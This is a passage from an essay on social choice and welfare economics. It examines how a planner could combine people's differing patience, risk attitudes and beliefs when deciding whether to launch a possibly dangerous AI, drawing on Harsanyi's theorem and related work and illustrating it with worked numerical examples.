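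For the twins, the day of the inheritance is a natural starting date. AI policy has several candidates, such as the day a government first regulates AI or the day the danger becomes widely known, and none stands out. Anyone who wanted patient people to prevail could argue for an early date. The difficulty arises even for one person. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats a person's successive selves as a group whose members have preferences about the whole life. It finds that measuring the person's total welfare by the first self's utility can violate unanimity among the selves, even if the person has no present bias.

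One solution is to discount each person's utility back to their birth. The economists Guillermo Calvo and Maurice Obstfeld did this in 1988 for a population in which lifespans are uncertain and new people keep being born. Their planner adds up these discounted lifetime utilities and keeps to its plans. If it instead discounted living people's utility to today and unborn people's utility to their birth, it would change how it evaluated each generation once that generation was born.

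Millner and Heal describe a planner of the same kind for people who differ in patience. The starting date is no longer arbitrary, but impatient people fare no better. If Tom and Ruth were both thirty and had equal weights at birth, Tom's future would now count about 170 times as much as Ruth's. Equal weights at birth would also favour the young over the old, unless the planner compensated by giving earlier generations more weight. *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (2026) warns that the age group a planner favours depends on people's circumstances and how the planner compares their gains, as well as on the discount rate.

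A perfectly consistent agent's first-day preferences decide everything it does afterwards, and Pitis sees no reason why people should be stuck with their ancestors' wishes. Pitis proposes a compromise between past and present called "historical discounting", in which each year's weights are a blend of the weights carried over from last year and a fresh set. Suppose the household's planner carries over 90% and takes 10% from a fresh, equal set, with the weights rescaled each year to add up to one. The planner then keeps its promise of a pause, and the impatient member's share levels off at about 12% instead of shrinking to nothing. The planner would keep this promise as long as it carried over at least half.

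Carrying over weights can achieve almost the full value of perfect consistency. Pitis varies the example of work and play so that the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. An agent that carries over 98% of its weights plays once, works for fifty days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the standards of the first day, this is worth 3.198, compared with a maximum of 3.200 for perfect consistency. For a launch, this suggests a government could keep short promises, such as a pause of a year or two, without tying its successors to its weights for decades. However, the agent can still break plans far enough ahead, and someone has to choose the rate of carry-over.

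### Asking every generation

Feng and Ke leave the planner's ranking fixed and change the meaning of unanimity. In their model, everyone lives for one period and has one child, who inherits their tastes. People care about their own generation's consumption and, to a lesser degree, that of later generations, but not about what happened before they were born. Under a condition Feng and Ke call intergenerational Pareto, the planner is required to prefer one policy to another only when everyone in the present generation and in every later one prefers it.

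This condition is easier to satisfy than ordinary unanimity, because more people have to agree before it binds the planner. In the earlier example, a policy changed utility by +41 this year, −130 next year and +100 the year after. Both members of the household wanted it, but a planner with their average discount factor of 0.65 refused. If a new generation takes over each year, next year's generation would face the loss of 130 followed by the gain of 100, which is worth −80 to its impatient member and −50 to its patient one. Both would oppose the policy, so the condition allows the planner to refuse it.

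Feng and Ke ask which constant discount factors a planner can use if it respects this form of unanimity and gives some positive weight to every person in every generation. If everyone has the same utility function and the number of generations is finite, the planner can use any factor above the least patient person's, so 0.65 is acceptable for the household. If no one's utility function is a weighted sum of the others', the planner's factor must be higher than the most patient person's.

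The proof needs only the first two years. The planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of individual ones, by a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Let λᵢ be the weight on person i's tastes in that sum. Only the first generation cares about consumption in the first year, so its member i must have a weight of exactly λᵢ. Two generations care about consumption in the second year: the first, which discounts it by δᵢ, and the second, which counts it in full and whose member i has some positive weight ωᵢ. The planner discounts the second year by its own factor δ. Since the utility functions are independent, the planner's total can match the individual totals only if they match for each person separately:

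λᵢδ = λᵢδᵢ + ωᵢ

Because ωᵢ is positive, δ must be larger than δᵢ for every person i. The second year matters both to the first generation and to the people who live in it, so a planner who counts both generations must value it more than the first generation does. When everyone has the same utility function, only the sum over all people has to match, so a large weight on impatient people can bring δ below the most patient person's δᵢ.

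A tiny difference in tastes can therefore change the result. Ruth and Tom have the same utility function, with discount factors of 0.80 and 0.95, while Mei has a different function and a factor of 0.80. A planner for these three could use a factor of 0.81. But if Tom's γ were 1.01 instead of 1, no one else would share his utility function, and the planner's factor would have to exceed 0.95. Feng and Ke acknowledge this jump and consider the higher figure more relevant because real people's tastes are almost never identical. With an infinite number of generations, the higher figure applies even when tastes are identical, because any positive weight on the most patient person eventually outgrows everything else, as it did for the planner with shifting weights.

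In a country of millions, somebody probably barely discounts the future. Feng and Ke conclude that unanimity across generations supports a discount rate close to zero, like the one in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate policy for the British government. A rate that low would not settle whether to launch an AI, because greater patience can raise or lower the risk that Jones's planner accepts. The theorem also doesn't require a patient planner to have any particular attitude to risk. The planner may use almost any mixture of people's utility functions, so it could be more patient than Tom and nearly as reluctant to gamble as Mei.

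The drawback of this solution is that the planner may overrule everyone alive. With a factor of 0.9, the household's planner still overrules both members by choosing 12 units next year over 10 now, though it can defend the choice on the grounds that next year's generation would prefer the 12. But that generation can't vote, and a government that delayed an AI launch against the wishes of its entire population would need a strong argument for speaking on behalf of the unborn. Economists have long disagreed about whether governments should count future people's preferences. Stephen Marglin, for example, held that a government's decisions should reflect only the preferences of people now living.

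Other economists would leave out people's concern for their descendants, because the planner already counts the descendants directly. Calvo and Obstfeld's planner, for example, counts only each person's own life, then weighs the generations against each other on ethical grounds, with weights that need not be related to anyone's patience. Feng and Ke's planner counts a grandchild's wellbeing for both the grandchild's sake and the grandparent's, which makes it more patient than everyone. Hayashi's planner, by contrast, never overrules a unanimous population at the start, but its later judgements must respect its earlier ones.

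### When the policy decides who will exist

Feng and Ke assume that the number of generations and the number of people in each are fixed, whatever the planner does. This assumption suits a policy on roads or carbon emissions better than an AI launch that might kill everyone. If the launch does kill everyone, the later generations whose agreement the planner needs will never exist.

The planner could consult only people who will exist whatever it chooses. When one option might cause immediate extinction, those are only the people already alive. Unanimity across generations then becomes ordinary unanimity, so Jackson and Yariv's theorem applies as before.

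The planner could instead consult everyone who might exist and count a life that never begins as zero. In the opening example, launching carries a 10% risk of extinction now and 6% in a year, and a year of life after a successful launch has a utility of 9.9. For someone who might be born decades later, each year of life has an expected utility of 8.9 if society launches now and 9.3 if it waits. All possible later generations would therefore want to wait, for as long as the danger kept falling and nothing else threatened to wipe out humanity first. They lose nothing from the delay because they would not have been alive during it. Ruth gains 1.3 units from launching now, but launching now also lowers the expected utility of future lives, and over four possible years of life, counted in full, that loss is larger than her gain.

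If the planner counts later people only on the condition that they are born, those people are indifferent between launch dates, because anyone who lives after a successful launch gets 9.9 a year whichever date society chose. Their preferences would therefore have no influence on the choice, even though it affects whether they live at all.

Feng and Ke's theorem doesn't determine which of these groups a planner should consult. That choice is essentially between Bostrom's person-affecting view and the impersonal view, and it can matter more than the exact discount rate. In the earlier comparison with Binder's rule, it changed the best wait from 9.5 to 39 years. The theorem is more useful for decisions that leave the population much the same, such as how much of the income from a safe AI to invest for later generations.

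## Adding up people with different attitudes to risk

Differences in risk aversion are easier to combine than differences in patience. A planner who adds up the utilities of patient and impatient people has no constant discount factor and therefore breaks earlier plans. But if people differ only in how willing they are to gamble, a planner who adds up their utilities is as coherent as any of them. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under a few conditions, adding up utilities is also the only method that respects unanimity. The planner must still decide how much weight to give each person. For two people in Jones's model of an AI launch, the highest acceptable risk of extinction can be anywhere from 2% to 36%, depending on the weights.

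### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a planner who ranks gambles for a fixed group of people. As Greaves sets it out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the theorem has three conditions:

- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The planner also ranks gambles by expected utility, using the same probabilities as everyone else.
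- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the planner, and if someone also finds it better, the planner must find it better.

Under these conditions, there are positive welfare weights such that the planner's utility for every outcome is the weighted sum of people's utilities for it.

To see why, suppose Lena gets the same expected utility from either of two policies, and so does Carl. Both are indifferent, so the planner must be too. The planner's value for a policy therefore depends only on Lena's and Carl's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two policies, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two policies would give them. The planner also follows expected utility, so its value must be halfway too. The same holds for a coin with any bias. Only a linear function has this property, so the planner must multiply each person's utility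 by a fixed number and add the results. Those numbers must be positive, because the planner has to approve whenever one person gains and nobody loses.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to show why the planner adds up the value of pleasing each person. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and neither wants a coconut. One coin toss gives both of them the fruit they want or gives both a coconut. A second toss decides which of them gets the fruit they want, while the other gets a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of getting the fruit they want under either toss, so the planner must be indifferent between the two tosses. If two coconuts count as zero, half the value of pleasing both people must equal half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. The value of pleasing both is therefore the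 value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone.

This step is also the most disputed, because it leaves the planner indifferent to whether people share the same fate. If the coconut is replaced with death, a 50% chance that both people die is exactly as bad as the certainty that one of them will. Jones acknowledges that his own model does the same, treating a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones notes that their view could justify lower cutoffs. Someone who dislikes inequality would make the opposite objection, that the chance of extinction is less bad, because a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody better off than the victims.

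*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) offers a criterion for planners who dislike inequality. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the level of wellbeing that, if everyone had it, would be as good as that outcome. The planner then takes the expected value of those levels. When a risk creates no inequality, this criterion follows people's own preferences about the risk. An AI launch that would either kill everyone or benefit everyone equally creates no inequality, so an aversion to inequality would not by itself change the decision.

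Addition works for people with different attitudes to risk because a shared probability multiplies everyone's utility by the same factor. If a launch has a 90% chance of success, Lena's total is 0.9 times her utility of success, Carl's is 0.9 times his, and the sum of their totals is 0.9 times the sum of their utilities. There is no such shared factor when people differ in patience or disagree about the probability.

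### A planner with average risk aversion

Under the theorem, the planner cannot average people's values of γ. Suppose Lena's γ is 1 and Carl's is 3, and they agree about everything else. They can choose between two AI projects. Project A has a 21% chance of multiplying everyone's consumption by ten and otherwise changes nothing. Project B has a 4.5% chance of killing everyone and otherwise doubles consumption. As in Jones's model, death has a utility of zero and a year at today's consumption has a utility of 6.

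| | γ | Utility of doubled consumption | Utility of tenfold consumption | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 1 | 6.693 | 8.303 | 6.48 | 6.39 |
| Carl | 3 | 6.375 | 6.495 | 6.10 | 6.09 |
| Average planner | 2 | 6.500 | 6.900 | 6.19 | 6.21 |

Lena and Carl both prefer A, but a planner with the average γ chooses B. Lena wants A for its chance of a tenfold gain. Carl has little use for extra money and wants A because it can't kill him. The planner values a tenfold gain much less than Lena does, so A has little appeal for it. It also values a doubling more than Carl does, so it will accept some danger to get one. A planner with the average discount factor failed in the same way, because it had neither person's reason for the choice they agreed on.

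A planner with any γ from 1.5 to 2.6 would also choose B. No CRRA function with a γ between 1 and 3 is a weighted sum of Lena's and Carl's, so Harsanyi's theorem implies that every other value in that range would produce the same conflict for some other pair of gambles.

A planner who adds up the two utilities chooses A, by 12.59 to 12.48. This planner has no fixed γ. With equal weights on the utilities in the table, its risk aversion at consumption c (with today's level at 1) is

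(c² + 3)/(c² + 1)

which is 2 at today's consumption, 1.4 if consumption doubles and 1.02 if it rises tenfold. Once people are rich, Carl is so close to his ceiling that further gains barely affect his total, and Lena's preferences decide. If consumption halves, the planner's risk aversion rises to 2.6, closer to Carl's. The least risk-averse people therefore dominate the planner's view of enormous gains, much as the most patient people dominate its view of the distant future. But here the planner never has to break a plan, because its utility function stays the same from year to year.

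Using average risk aversion causes no conflict with unanimity if the planner is only deciding whether to launch one AI at a given risk. If Lena and Carl would both launch, so would anyone with a γ between theirs, and the same holds if both would refuse. The conflict appears when the planner must compare several projects with different mixtures of danger and reward, which is closer to the choice a government regulating AI would face.

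### The weights decide the cutoff

Consider the version of Jones's launch decision in which AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and doesn't lengthen lives. Lena would accept an extinction risk of up to 36.4%, and Carl would accept up to 1.9%. A planner who adds up their utilities has the cutoff

p* = (w_L S_L p_L + w_C S_C p_C) / (w_L S_L + w_C S_C)

where p_L and p_C are their own cutoffs, w_L and w_C are their weights, and S_L and S_C are their total utilities from life after a successful launch. The collective cutoff is thus an average of the two individual cutoffs, and the planner can put it almost anywhere between them.

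Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, because a person's utility has no natural unit. If we double all of Lena's utilities, she makes the same choices, but her influence on the sum doubles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can always choose units that hide the weights, so that the planner seems to be taking an unweighted sum. An unweighted sum can therefore still favor some people over others, depending on the units chosen.

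The next table applies several plausible rules for setting the units. Death counts as zero for both people unless a rule sets a different value. The last two columns show the results when the promised benefits of AI are larger.

| Rule | 10% growth | 30% growth | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena decides alone | 36.4% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Carl decides alone | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| A little extra consumption today counts equally | 23.6% | 51.5% | 100% |
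| A life without AI counts equally | 22.8% | 50.3% | 100% |
| A life after a successful launch counts equally | 19.1% | 34.5% | 51.3% |
| The gain from not launching to success counts equally | 3.6% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| One planner with γ = 2 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% |

The rule that equalises gains gives much lower cutoffs than the other three. Carl's gain from AI is tiny compared with the value he places on being alive, so making it count as much as Lena's means giving a large weight to everything he values, including his survival. With 10% growth, his loss from dying after a success would be 53 times his possible gain from the launch, while Lena's would be less than three times hers.

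Choosing γ = 2, midway between 1 and 3, comes close to siding with Carl in this decision. To reach a cutoff of 4.9% by addition, a planner who started by treating everyone's life after success as equally valuable would have to multiply Carl's weight by more than ten. Economists who choose γ = 2 as a moderate value are making a similar choice about whose preferences matter, though the model does not show this.

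In a singularity, Lena's utility has no ceiling, so she outweighs Carl completely under two of the rules. Philosophers call her a "utility monster", someone who gets so much more from resources than others do that a planner who adds up utilities would give them everything. The online essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts on the combined preferences of humanity. When a reader raised the problem of utility monsters, its author replied that the AI could multiply the monster's utility by a small number. This works if the monster's utility is finite, but infinite utility stays infinite when multiplied by any positive number, so the planner has to cap Lena's utility instead.

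### Where the weights could come from

The rule about extra consumption resembles ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. When incomes differ, the rule gives richer people's lives much more weight, which few people would want in a decision about human extinction. Suppose two people have a γ of 2, and one consumes half of today's average while the other consumes twice the average. By the earlier calculation, the poorer person values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and the richer person at 13. In dollars, the richer person's year is then worth about 21 times as much as the poorer person's. If we instead give both people the same utility function and add their utilities directly, the ratio is only 1.3.

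Giving everyone's present life the same value avoids this and still lets people differ in what they would risk it for. The two rules based on success are harder to defend because they depend on what AI offers. When the promised growth rate rises from 10% to 30%, the planner has to reduce Lena's weight relative to Carl's, although neither person has changed. Harsanyi's theorem requires the same weights in every comparison, so the planner would have to set them using one reference outcome and keep them for new projects.

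Harsanyi also had an argument for equal weights. Imagine an observer who must choose a policy without knowing which member of society they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. If this observer maximizes expected utility, social welfare is the "arithmetical mean" of everyone's utilities, in the words of a passage quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but held that people choosing this way would try to make the worst position in society as good as possible. Even if we side with Harsanyi, the observer still has to compare being Lena after a successful launch with being Carl after one, which is the comparison we needed in the first place.

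Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the deeper objection that the utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles and need not measure how well their lives go. Lena might be far happier than Carl with ten times the consumption, or she might just like taking chances. If she just likes taking chances, it's unclear why that should give her more say over everyone's survival. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, recount how economists acclaimed Harsanyi's theorems as pathbreaking until Sen argued that they had little relevance to ethics.

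Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words such as "wellbeing" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory. People could judge that one life was better than another, but there was no settled fact about how many times better. On this view, Harsanyi gave wellbeing a precise measure and did not confuse it with a different quantity that already had one. This is a reasonable defence of using gambles to compare Lena's possible lives. But Greaves deliberately sets aside comparisons between people, so the argument can't determine how large Lena's unit of wellbeing should be relative to Carl's.

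Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* proposes a common unit based on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If every noticeable step counts equally, Lena's influence depends on how much happier she would feel, not on her taste for gambling. Researchers might estimate this for familiar changes in income, but it is much harder to see how they could count the steps between life today and life after a singularity.

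We could also work backwards from moral judgements to the weights. The philosopher Jake Nebel describes a view of John Broome's on which our judgements about trade-offs between people determine the weights, though Nebel prefers to think that there is some independent way of comparing people. Broome's approach can't justify a cutoff that the planner has already assumed, but it limits which other cutoffs the planner can then choose. Suppose a planner for Lena and Carl is confident that 10% is the highest acceptable risk for an AI that brings 10% growth. The weights that produce this cutoff also imply a cutoff of 26% for an AI that brings 30% growth. A planner who finds 26% unacceptable has to revise the first judgement or give up one of Harsanyi's conditions.

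Whatever the weights, a Harsanyi planner never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. A comment on the essay about combining humanity's preferences gives an example in which one agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with staples. If they fought for control, each would have a 30% chance of winning. A 50–50 lottery is better for both than fighting, while choosing either outright leaves one of them worse off than fighting would. Someone who thinks each agent deserves a fair chance will want the lottery, but an expected-utility planner values it no more than the better of the two sure outcomes. Likewise, if Lena wants a launch and Carl doesn't, the planner can't value a coin toss just because it treats them fairly.

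### Gains that people can divide

So far Lena and Carl have had the same level of consumption. If they can divide the income from AI, the person who minds risk less can take on more of it. Suppose each consumes 1 today, and an extra unit counts equally whichever of them gets it at this point. If their joint consumption then rises from 2 to 10, the split with the highest total utility gives 8 to Lena and 2 to Carl. Carl gets little of the boom, but under the same rule he also loses less in a slump. If joint consumption falls to 0.625, he still gets 0.5.

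Gollier and Zeckhauser use a measure called tolerance for fluctuations, which for CRRA utility is a person's consumption divided by γ. More tolerant people take a larger share of every change in total income, and the group's tolerance is the sum of its members'. Today, Lena's tolerance is 1 and Carl's is 1/3. Their joint consumption is 2, so the pair behaves like a single representative person whose γ is 2 ÷ 4/3, or 1.5. This is below the pair's average γ of 2, and it falls as they get richer, reaching 1.15 when they consume 10 together. Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2007), in *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules*, study economies in which people agree on the probabilities but differ in their attitudes to risk.

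Gollier and Zeckhauser show that the group's discount rate is an average of individual rates, weighted by the same tolerance. Suppose two people have equal consumption, one with a discount rate of 2% and the other with a rate of 8%. If the patient one has a γ of 1 and the impatient one a γ of 3, the group's rate is 3.5%. If we swap their values of γ, it is 6.5%. The more tolerant person has more influence because they do most of the shifting of consumption between years. Someone with no tolerance for fluctuations would have no influence on the group's discount rate.

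The group's rate then declines over time if people's tolerance rises with their consumption, as it does with CRRA utility. Patient people save and become richer, so their tolerance and their share of the average grow. This happens whether or not patient people are also more risk-averse. If tolerance did not depend on consumption, each person's share would stay constant, and so would the group's rate.

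Rates calculated in this way would mislead a planner who used them for decisions about human survival, because nobody can sell their share of an extinction risk. In Jones's model, a γ of 1.5 gives a cutoff of 10.3% for an AI that brings 10% growth. But Carl would refuse any risk above 2.6% even in return for infinite consumption, so no division of the income could compensate him for a 10% risk. A launch at that risk would impose Lena's risk tolerance on Carl.

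Differences in risk aversion also complicate judgements about how equally to divide AI's benefits. Economists often treat inequality as a lottery in which we might turn out to be anyone, and ask how much income a risk-averse person would give up to remove the lottery. Eden (2020), in *Welfare Analysis with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, points out that it is unclear whose risk aversion to use when people differ. She proposes repeating the thought experiment until the disagreement disappears.

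Suppose one person consumes 1 and the other consumes 4. Lena would consider an equal chance of either position as good as a certain 2, so 2 is her certainty equivalent. Carl's is 1.37. In the next round, they evaluate an equal chance of 2 or 1.37, and their certainty equivalents are 1.66 and 1.60. After another round, both are about 1.63. By this method, a society where both consume 1.63 is as good as the unequal one, where average consumption is 2.5, so up to 35% of total income would be worth giving up for equality. The procedure uses both people's attitudes to risk without needing a unit for comparing their utilities, though it treats their consumption levels as comparable.

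### When the date is uncertain

Certainty equivalents also offer a way around the conflict over patience. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) studies time lotteries, in which people receive one reward at an uncertain date. If the date is certain, a planner can use an intermediate discount factor. But the impossibility returns once the date is uncertain, so a planner who follows expected utility must again either give up stationarity or follow only one person's preferences.

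Mu and colleagues avoid it by averaging certainty equivalents instead of utilities. Suppose a safe AI is equally likely to be ready now or in ten years. For the household member with a discount factor of 0.5, this is as good as having it for certain in 1.0 years, and for the member with a factor of 0.8, it is as good as having it for certain in 2.65 years. A planner who weights these certainty equivalents equally treats the lottery as a certain wait of 1.82 years. If everything happens a year later, each person's certainty equivalent rises by one year and so does the average, so the planner's ranking is stationary. The ranking also respects unanimity, because if both people's certainty equivalents are lower for one lottery than for another, the average is lower too. Mu and colleagues prove that every planner with a stationary, continuous ranking that respects unanimity must average certainty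 equivalents.

Both people's figures are well below the average wait of five years, because constant discounting implies a preference for uncertain dates. Real people often don't have this preference, and in an experiment that Mu and colleagues cite, only 2.9% of subjects always preferred the uncertain date. This weakens the case for insisting that a planner use expected discounted utility.

The planner does have to give up expected utility, and this can make it somewhat inconsistent. The household's planner prefers the gamble between now and ten years to an AI that is certain to arrive in 1.9 years. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a breakthrough that would deliver the AI immediately, and we ask the planner to choose in advance what happens if the breakthrough fails. It chooses the certain 1.9 years, because the whole prospect is then equivalent to a wait of 0.75 years, compared with 0.77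 if it chooses the gamble. Once the breakthrough has failed, it prefers the gamble again. This planner keeps to its plans when only time passes, but it can abandon them when it learns that a possibility it had planned for has happened.

The solution applies only when everyone values the reward in the same way and each option brings a single reward on a single date. It could help a planner choose between research programmes that will produce a safe AI at different times, but it doesn't cover a launch that might cause extinction.

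### Caring about risk itself

In expected-utility theory, Carl is cautious only because extra consumption does little for him. Many philosophers think it can also be rational to give bad outcomes extra weight because they are bad, however much we value money. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of this kind. As Mogensen explains in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024), it starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a launch where extinction has a utility of zero, the value is

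r(1 − p) × utility of success

If r leaves probabilities unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(x) = x², a 90% chance of success counts as 81%, so a person treats a 10% risk of extinction like a 19% risk. In the launch decision with 10% growth, this weighting would lower Lena's cutoff from 36.4% to 20.2% and Carl's from 1.9% to 0.9%. A person with log utility can therefore be fairly cautious about extinction, which isn't possible in the standard model.

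In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak argues that climate policy should give more weight to the worse possibilities, while still taking account of the better ones and the costs of precaution. Buchak bases this on the principle that when we choose for others, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution at caring roughly five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half.

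Applied to AI, this default favours a low extinction risk, but it doesn't always favour delay. An old man might have a 90% chance of benefiting from a launch now. If society waits for a launch with a 94% chance of success, he has a 50% chance of living to see it, so his chance of benefiting is 47%. With r(x) = x², the two chances count as 81% and 22%, so his caution makes waiting even less attractive, leaving aside the years he would enjoy in the meantime.

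Harsanyi's result also fails even if everyone has the same attitude to risk. Under expected utility, a planner can add up people's wellbeing within each outcome and then allow for risk, or work out the gamble's value for each person and then add those values, and get the same answer either way. With a curved r, the two methods can give different answers. Mogensen shows this with a lottery of 100 tickets. Each cell below gives Afryea's prize and then Beom-seok's, in millions of dollars.

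| Ticket drawn | Gamble E | Gamble F |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 90–99 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| 100 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every row, E and F give out the same prizes, though sometimes the two people swap them, so a planner who first adds up wellbeing must be indifferent between E and F. But both people prefer F. It guarantees Afryea a million, and it gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of five million, which he prefers to an 11% chance of one million. Most people make these same choices in the Allais paradox, a famous puzzle about decisions under risk. If five million is worth twice as much as one million and r(x) = x², Afryea values F at 1 and E at 0.990, and Beom-seok values F at 0.020 and E at 0.012.

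This conflict doesn't arise for a launch that would either kill everyone or enrich everyone, as long as people have the same r. The two methods give different results when an event is good for one person and bad for another, as ticket 100 is. When everyone ranks the possible outcomes in the same order, the sum of people's risk-weighted utilities equals the risk-weighted utility of the sum, even if they differ in γ. The conflict can return if AI benefits some people and harms others, for example by making some rich and others unemployed.

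The philosopher Richard Pettigrew combines people's risk functions into one, giving more weight to the cautious, and uses the result to judge total wellbeing. Mogensen objects that this could lead us to choose E, or at least see nothing wrong with it, when both people affected want F. In reply, Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) defends the principle that the attitudes of the people affected should determine the attitude we use. Pettigrew argues that we have to justify to them how we deal with risk, and that the goals we pursue may have a separate moral basis. Mogensen answers that a duty to defer to other people's attitudes must come from respect for them, and that such respect would hardly allow us to ignore what they both want. This seems right when everyone affected agrees, as in this example, but it gives less guidance about Lena and Carl, where any decision overrides somebody.

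*Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* applies Pettigrew's approach to the long-term future. In one example, humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of a wonderful billion years and a one in ten million chance of an equally terrible billion years. With r(x) = x^1.5, the wonderful future counts as if its probability were about one in 32 million, and the terrible one as if it were about one in 7 million. The terrible future then gets nearly five times as much weight, although it is a hundred times less likely. A planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing should therefore prefer to hasten human extinction. Pettigrew stays agnostic about what to conclude, and notes that many people will take the result as a reason to reject the moral theory that leads to it.

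Mogensen rejects an earlier step in the argument. To respect people's attitudes to risk, we must work out how good a gamble is for each of them, but a person who might never exist has no level of wellbeing in the outcomes where they don't exist. Their risk-weighted wellbeing is therefore undefined, and we can defer only to people who will exist whatever we choose. For an AI launch that might kill everyone at once, those are the people alive today. Some philosophers assign zero wellbeing to people who never exist, which would remove this objection, but Mogensen finds that idea incredible.

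Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, also reject the case for hastening extinction. They go further than Mogensen by disputing that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. If they are right, a planner may use its own attitude to risk, and Carl's greater caution would not by itself be a reason to be more careful with his life than with Lena's.

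## When unanimous agreement should not bind the planner

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. But people disagree about the danger from AI, and two of them may approve the same launch only because each holds a belief the other rejects. Many economists think a planner need not respect such an agreement. Some would overrule a unanimous population even when everyone holds the same beliefs, because they judge a policy by how people end up rather than by the chances each had beforehand.

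### Approving a launch for incompatible reasons

Suppose Lena, whose γ is 1, thinks a launch has a 30% chance of killing everyone, while Carl, whose γ is 3, puts the chance at 1%. As before, the AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year without lengthening lives. Lena's risk cutoff is 36.4% and Carl's is 1.9%, so both approve. The planner then learns that Lena's figure is right. The table shows the expected utilities, scaled so that a little extra consumption today counts equally for both.

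| | No launch | Launch, by own belief | Launch, if the risk is 30% | Launch, if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 350.0 | 385.0 | 385.0 | 544.5 |
| Carl | 316.7 | 319.5 | 225.9 | 319.5 |
| Total | 666.7 | 704.5 | 610.9 | 864.0 |

At a risk of 30%, Carl loses far more from the launch than Lena gains. The joint cutoff on this scale is 23.6%, so a planner who adds up their utilities would reject the launch even though both of them want it. Carl would reject it too if he knew what the planner knows.

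Mongin makes the case for disregarding such agreements in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, dating from 1997). He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that a preference alone gives a planner no reason to act, so the planner has to look at the reasons behind it, which here are people's probabilities and utilities. If those reasons conflict, the shared preference has no force. The planner may still build the bridge, but has to decide on some other basis.

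### Why no choice of belief avoids the conflict

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, showed that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a planner cannot respect every unanimous agreement, whatever probabilities it adopts.

A bet shows why unanimous agreement should not always bind the planner. Suppose an audit will look for a serious flaw in the AI. Lena thinks it has a 30% chance of finding one, while Carl thinks the chance is 1%. We measure their utilities in units that already include the planner's welfare weights. If the audit finds a flaw, Lena gains 6 units and Carl loses 6. If it doesn't, Lena loses 1 and Carl gains 1. Lena expects to gain 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1 units, and Carl expects to gain 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 6 = 0.93. Even if arranging the bet reduces each person's utility by 0.1 units, both want it. But their total utility then falls by 0.2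 whatever the audit finds, so the planner rejects the bet at every probability of finding a flaw, including Lena's and Carl's.

The planner can avoid the conflict only by giving one person no weight. Mongin's theorem therefore leads to a kind of dictatorship, in which the planner copies somebody's probabilities or somebody's utility function. If the planner must also favour any policy that is better for one person and worse for nobody, the planner cannot do even this, because no one's utility can have a weight of zero.

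### Counting only some agreements

Most economists who write about this problem keep expected utility and weaken unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and calling off the duel at 0, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five-sixths. Both may want to fight, even though they can't both have that high a chance of winning.

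Under the restricted principle, unanimity counts only if everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the outcomes of the policies being compared. This implies that the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of people's utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that the planner's probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs. (The theorem itself allows zero or negative weights, but further conditions can exclude them.) For example, if everyone gives an event a probability of one half, everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't. The planner must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half.

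A planner can weight beliefs differently from utilities, so it can trust Lena's forecasts more than Carl's without caring more about her interests. If it weights their forecasts equally, it puts the risk of the launch at 15.5% and goes ahead. It refuses only if it gives Lena's forecast more than about 78% of the weight. The restricted principle therefore allows the planner to overrule Lena and Carl but doesn't require it to.

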